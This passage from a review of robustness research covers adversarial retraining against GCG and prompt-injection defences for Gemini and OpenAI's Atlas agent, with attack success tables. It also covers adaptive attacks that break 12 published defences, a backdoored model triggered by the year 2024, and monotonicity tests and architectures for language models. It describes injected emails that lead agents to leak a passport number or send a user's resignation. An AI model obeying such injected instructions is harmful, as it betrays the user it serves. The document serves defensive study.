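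Howe and colleagues then retrained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked some training examples with GCG, added 200 of the results to a pool whether or not the attacks had succeeded, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust but used more computation in total, because each round required more.

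Larger models were also better protected against some attacks they had not been trained on. The attacks used in training added text at the end of the input. When an attacker inserted text slightly before the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

At every model size, the attacker had the advantage if both sides increased their computation. Suppose that when a defender doubles the computation used for retraining, an attacker needs only 1.4 times as much as before to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their computation will then succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage. But they are extrapolating from classifiers, and they retrained mostly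 with GCG, which needs more computation to find training examples than attacks on embeddings or activations do.

### Gemini and indirect prompt injection

Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results from retraining a commercial model. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contains hidden instructions to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation. An attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls the function that sends the correct information.

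Google built its training data in three steps:

1. It generated many realistic conversations with different tools and kinds of private information.
2. Automated attackers searched for instructions that worked, and a language model turned these into thousands of variations.
3. For each successful attack, Google added a warning to the prompt and collected replies in which Gemini ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

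Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to give those replies without the warning, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The training included attacks on email but not on the calendar, so calendar attacks tested whether the protection extended to a new tool. The table shows the success rate of the best instructions each attack method found. TAP and Actor-Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens.

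| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0, no defence | Gemini 2.5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Retraining almost eliminated the attacks that look like gibberish, but TAP still extracted the passport number in nearly every calendar conversation. Google thinks that Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why attacks in ordinary language remained effective. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the two models also differ in other ways.

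Google first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Google says it would have overestimated the model's robustness if it had stopped there. Image researchers had the same problem when they tested retrained networks with attacks made for other networks.

A simple warning worked better than retraining in the hardest case. Telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 100% to 10.8%. With both the warning and retraining, the rate was 6.2%. But such a warning can stop a user from deliberately sharing private information with someone they trust. Google doesn't report how often the retrained model wrongly refuses requests, only that its score on LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers, matched those of other leading models.

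### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read websites and act in a user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act if it read the text. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI expects access to the agent's full reasoning to give its attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see it.

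In one simulated case, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on successful attacks like this one and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

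The company describes how the loop works, but it gives no success rates before or after retraining and no figures for wrongly refused tasks, so readers can't tell how much protection the loop adds. It expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will never be fully "solved". It advises users to limit which accounts the agent can access, check the agent's requests for confirmation, and give it narrow instructions.

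### When attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections stand up to attackers who know about them. For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked a suitable attack for each defence and adjusted it to that defence. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model, and more than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

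Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, and none was robust. Two that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but they let through more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. Three of the defences train the model on attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injections. The hope behind all three is that training on varied attacks will protect against new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence can't be considered robust if any well-adapted attack defeats it.

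This standard is demanding because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. They tested whether a defence could be broken, and deliberately didn't measure how hard it was to break. Google and OpenAI instead defend retraining as one layer among several, saying it makes attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but they don't think a day's work on a cluster of chips is enough.

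Both positions can be right about the same model. Contractors took twice as long to fool Ziegler and colleagues' classifier after retraining, which would matter to a casual attacker but not to a determined one. But once a successful attack is public, others can use it without repeating that work. A developer who relies on attacks being hard to find therefore also has to notice new ones and respond quickly.

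Testing only with adapted attacks can also mislead. In Google's tests of eight defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to the defence did worse than attacks designed for the undefended model in 8 of 24 cases. Google suspects the cause is an effect similar to gradient masking. Developers therefore need to test with both kinds of attack.

### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable, and the proof extends his reasoning to AI. In the NIST paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) makes an argument of this kind and concludes that, whatever the safety policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

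The paper treats a safeguard as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It first assumes that prompts can be any length. Vassilev argues that the policy must then block infinitely many of them, since adding harmless text to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that is just as harmful. The statement at the centre of the argument is "every program that prints prompt $x$ is longer than $n$". A million repetitions of one letter would fail this test for a large $n$, because a short program can print them. A million random letters would almost certainly pass. The argument then runs as follows:

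1. There are only finitely many programs of length $n$ or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and print that prompt.
3. The search program needs to store only the number $n$ and a fixed set of instructions. Storing $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million, so for a large enough $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$.
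4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt.

This reasoning shows that a checker can't prove certain facts about how compressible a prompt is, but not that it must fail to recognise a harmful prompt. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would let no harmful prompt through. The search in the second step also runs through the blocked prompts one by one, so the argument requires a program that can already identify them.

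Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a table could in principle list the right decision for each. But Vassilev says there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt.

Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their safeguards to cover them. The experiments on Gemini and on the 12 published defences support that advice better than the theorem does. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer retraining to other ways of updating a system.

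NIST has since published a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its guide to attacks on machine learning and defences against them (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). When NIST announced the draft in November, it said the guide focuses on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, but it didn't mention adversarial training. The draft is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

### Faults that retraining can hide

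Training a model against the faults that developers can see may teach it to hide them. Google illustrates this danger in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, pose a related problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built a model that behaved harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

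Attacks on internal activations may help here, because they can provoke the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues used them to remove backdoors from models more effectively than ordinary training did. They didn't need to know the trigger, but they needed a rough description of the harmful behaviour, which a developer who doesn't suspect a fault won't have.

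## Testing and building monotonicity in language models

Unlike loan applications, which can be ranked by income, texts have no built-in order. Before testing or constraining a language model for monotonicity, researchers therefore have to decide which texts to compare and what should rise from one to the next. Most take the order from something in the text, such as a date, a threshold or a logical implication. One group has instead tried to define an order on the model's internal activations.

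### Forecasts that should move in one direction

Forecasting questions are convenient for testing monotonicity because the answer to one question can limit the answer to another. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, then to be consistent it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A tester can spot a violation years before anyone knows the result.

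Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote 50 questions about quantities that can only move one way. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall, for example, and the men's 100-metre record time can't rise. They asked each question for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and scored the five answers by

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

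where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts, with its sign reversed for quantities that should fall. The score is 0 for perfect order and 1 for complete reversal. They called a score above 0.2 a strong violation. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives only 0.05, so a strong violation takes considerable disorder. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

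In the same study, Fluri and colleagues tested whether a worse criminal record ever made GPT-3.5-turbo more willing to grant bail. They described 1,560 suspects to the model and asked whether to grant bail, then asked again after making the records better or worse, for instance by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The researchers suggest violations were rarer here because each description contained only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easier to apply.

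Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on pairs of events in which the first implies the second, so the first can't be more likely than the second. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 27% of pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 18% of pairs based on news articles. An inconsistency counted as a failure only if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

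### Separate chats and shared ones

More recent models still make these mistakes, but the results depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, wrote ten series of questions with six thresholds each. In separate chats, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a 70% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. They also tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and whether two wordings of one question got the same answer. With separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios.

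When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% of them. In a shared chat, a model can use its earlier answers to keep the next one consistent. The answers may still be inaccurate, since a poor first forecast can skew the later ones. Asking questions in sequence also doesn't help when different users ask related questions in separate chats.

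The high rates for separate chats are partly due to a strict test. Filbry and colleagues counted a series as a violation if any two of its six forecasts were in the wrong order, however small the difference. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so two forecasts that should be nearly equal could easily swap places by chance. The rates therefore aren't comparable with those for GPT-4 or o1-mini.

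Other tests give a more favourable picture of some models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on chains of outcomes within one event, where each outcome implies the next, and most did very well. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found large differences between models. They asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the forecast that has to change most. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The measure covers all the laws of probability, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency came from violations of monotonicity.

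### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

A developer who finds two forecasts in the wrong order still has to decide which one to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. The same problem arises when COMET, a tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, averages the scores in a counterexample.

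Yuan and colleagues looked for the missing information in the reasons the model gave for each forecast. They started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web, and used another model to write related questions, including some about series of events in which each implies the next. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasons for a group of questions and revise them. Its training penalised inaccuracy, inconsistency and large departures from the original forecasts about equally. The monotonicity penalty is a soft constraint, much like the hints that Sill and Abu-Mostafa used in 1996.

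On 1,587 new questions, the original forecasts moved the wrong way by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting correctly ordered steps as zero. The table shows how several corrections changed this average and the Brier score. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | Change in monotonicity violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −82.5% | −9.3% |
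| Average of ten forecasts per question | −53.5% | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that restores consistency | −100% | −2.8% |
| Untrained language model | −100% | +4.0% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy most but left some violations, so a developer who needs guaranteed consistency would have to add the smallest-change correction afterwards. Without the reasons, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The method handles only relationships already identified, and Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time keep them from applying it to large groups of questions.

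Training on a fixed list of rules can also teach a model to satisfy only those rules. Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecaster's answers for one kind of inconsistency at a time. The forecaster became more consistent in that respect, but not reliably in others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They suggest adversarial training, in which a second system looks for the questions most likely to expose an inconsistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes adversarial retraining of this kind, in which the adversary would search for violations of monotonicity and the other laws of probability instead of working through a list.

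### An order on the model's activations

These tests apply only to questions with a known logical link. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) wanted a constraint that applies to any text. They argue that some prompts are stronger versions of others, and that a model's internal activations should preserve this order. For example, "The medication has severe side effects and requires medical supervision" is stronger than "The medication has side effects", and a request to explain a process safely is stricter than a request to explain it.

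In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a token's activations at a given layer form its hidden state. Cooper and colleagues choose $p$ directions in the space of hidden states, called semantic axes, and store them as the rows of a matrix $A$. For a hidden state $h$, the product $Ah$ gives its score on each axis. One state counts as at least as strong as another if it scores at least as high on every axis. Two states are not comparable if each scores higher than the other on some axis.

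To find the axes, Cooper and colleagues propose training simple models to tell the weaker prompt from the stronger one in a set of ordered pairs, or taking directions from existing classifiers. People still have to decide which texts are stronger, and poorly chosen axes would preserve an order that means little. SenSR, the fairness method, depends on a similar choice.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. Cooper and colleagues replace the feed-forward part with

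$$F(h) = h + A^\dagger g(Ah).$$

Here $g$ is a small network with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation function, so its outputs can't fall when the axis scores rise. The matrix $A^\dagger$ converts changes in axis scores into changes in the hidden state. It satisfies $AA^\dagger = I$, so using $A$ to convert these back into axis scores recovers the original changes.

The proof that this preserves order takes one line. If $Ah \le Ah'$, then $g(Ah) \le g(Ah')$, so

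$$AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah) \;\le\; Ah' + g(Ah') = AF(h').$$

Suppose the only axis is (0.6, 0.8) and $g$ halves its input. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.6 and 0.8. The update adds 0.3 to the first score and 0.4 to the second, giving 0.9 and 1.2, so the second state still scores higher.

Cooper and colleagues leave attention unconstrained because it is where one word affects another, and the word "not" has to be able to turn a strong claim into a weak one. Meaning can therefore reverse through attention but not in the feed-forward step. They compare this design to a logic circuit that allows negation only at its inputs.

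This freedom also limits the guarantee, which covers only the feed-forward step inside each layer. If attention or the rescaling between layers puts two states in the wrong order, the feed-forward step preserves that order. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is monotonic. A stronger safety instruction could still produce a less cautious answer.

### What the experiment measured

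Cooper and colleagues applied the design to T5-small, a model with about 60 million weights, and trained it to summarise text. They compared it with the original pretrained model and with a version trained on the same data without the constraint. They attacked the models with HotFlip, which computes the gradient of the loss for each token, picks the five positions with the largest gradients, and swaps in the tokens it estimates will increase the loss most. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary, and a higher score means a closer match.

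| Model | ROUGE-L | Average rise in loss under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 26.6 | 21.3% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, no constraint | 25.0 | 16.2% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned, monotonic | 24.2 | 5.2% | 19% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. The constraint lowered the attack success rate by 44 percentage points and the summary score by 0.8 points. The summary scores come from 200 news articles, and their margins of error overlap. The attack results come from 100 articles and one training run. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results, which they take as a sign of stability. But they attacked the same trained models each time, so the repeats don't show whether another training run would give the same result. The paper's appendix describes experiments with five seeds, but the results tables cover only one.

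The paper also defines a successful attack in two ways. The description of the method requires ROUGE-L to fall by more than 10%, but the results section requires the loss to rise by more than 10%. The reported figures fit the second definition and imply that the loss before the attack was about 2.2 for the unconstrained model and 2.7 for the monotonic one. An attack therefore had to raise the loss by about 0.22 to succeed against the unconstrained model and by about 0.27 against the monotonic one. The higher threshold made the monotonic model look somewhat better, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the average rise in loss was also smaller for that model (0.14, compared with 0.35). The paper doesn't report how much worse the summaries became under attack.

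A second attack searched for short strings of tokens that would raise the loss on any article when placed in front of it. The strings raised the loss by less than 1% on all three models, too little to distinguish the models.

Cooper and colleagues present the work as a response to jailbreaks in the abstract, and say in the introduction that the monotonic models resist them better, but their experiments include no jailbreaks. They tested a summarisation model, which has no refusals to bypass, so the results can't show whether the design would stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. They also didn't test whether the model keeps pairs like the two medication warnings in order, which was the reason for the constraint.

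### Robust, or only harder to attack by gradient

Cooper and colleagues attribute the result to weaker gradients. Because the weights in $g$ are non-negative, raising the axis scores can only push the units in its first layer upwards. If the activation function flattens out at high values, units that reach the flat part stay there as the scores rise further. These units contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so HotFlip has less gradient information to guide its attack.

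This depends on an activation function that flattens at high values. ReLU doesn't, and the paper doesn't name the function it used. The update also adds $g$'s output to the original state $h$, so flat units block only the gradient through $g$, while the gradient through $h$ can always pass unchanged.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that the model is robust. Weak gradients can keep an attack from finding harmful word swaps that still exist, as in gradient masking. One test would be to try the swaps that fooled the unconstrained model on the monotonic one. Another would be to measure the loss for many swaps and keep those that raise it most, as the GCG attack does, instead of relying on the gradient to predict their effect. The paper reports neither test for word swaps.

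It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from monotonicity. An ordinary feed-forward network in T5-small can change all 512 numbers in a hidden state independently, while the replacement can move the state only along the chosen axes. With ten axes, that would be only ten independent directions. The paper doesn't report how many axes it used. This restriction alone might make a model less sensitive to word swaps, whatever the signs of its weights. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to train the same design with unrestricted weights in $g$.

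Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only T5-small and offer no formal proof of robustness. They name larger models and stronger guarantees as future work. No replication or larger test of their design seems to have been published yet.

*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) describes a related method that has been applied to larger models because it constrains much less. It leaves the inside of the model unconstrained and adds an output stage for questions with ordered answers, such as whether "some", "most" or "all" students passed. This stage reduces the text to one number between 0 and 1, then picks the label whose central value is nearest. If two neighbouring labels have central values of 0.5 and 0.8, the answer switches at 0.65 and can't switch back as the number rises.

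In tests on models with up to 72 billion weights, this method was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on single-step questions. It scored 5.5 percentage points higher on a test of whether answers stay in order across different sentences. The guarantee applies only after the model has extracted the number. If the model extracts 0.6 from "15 of 20 students passed" and 0.7 from "14 of 20", the larger share can still get the weaker label.
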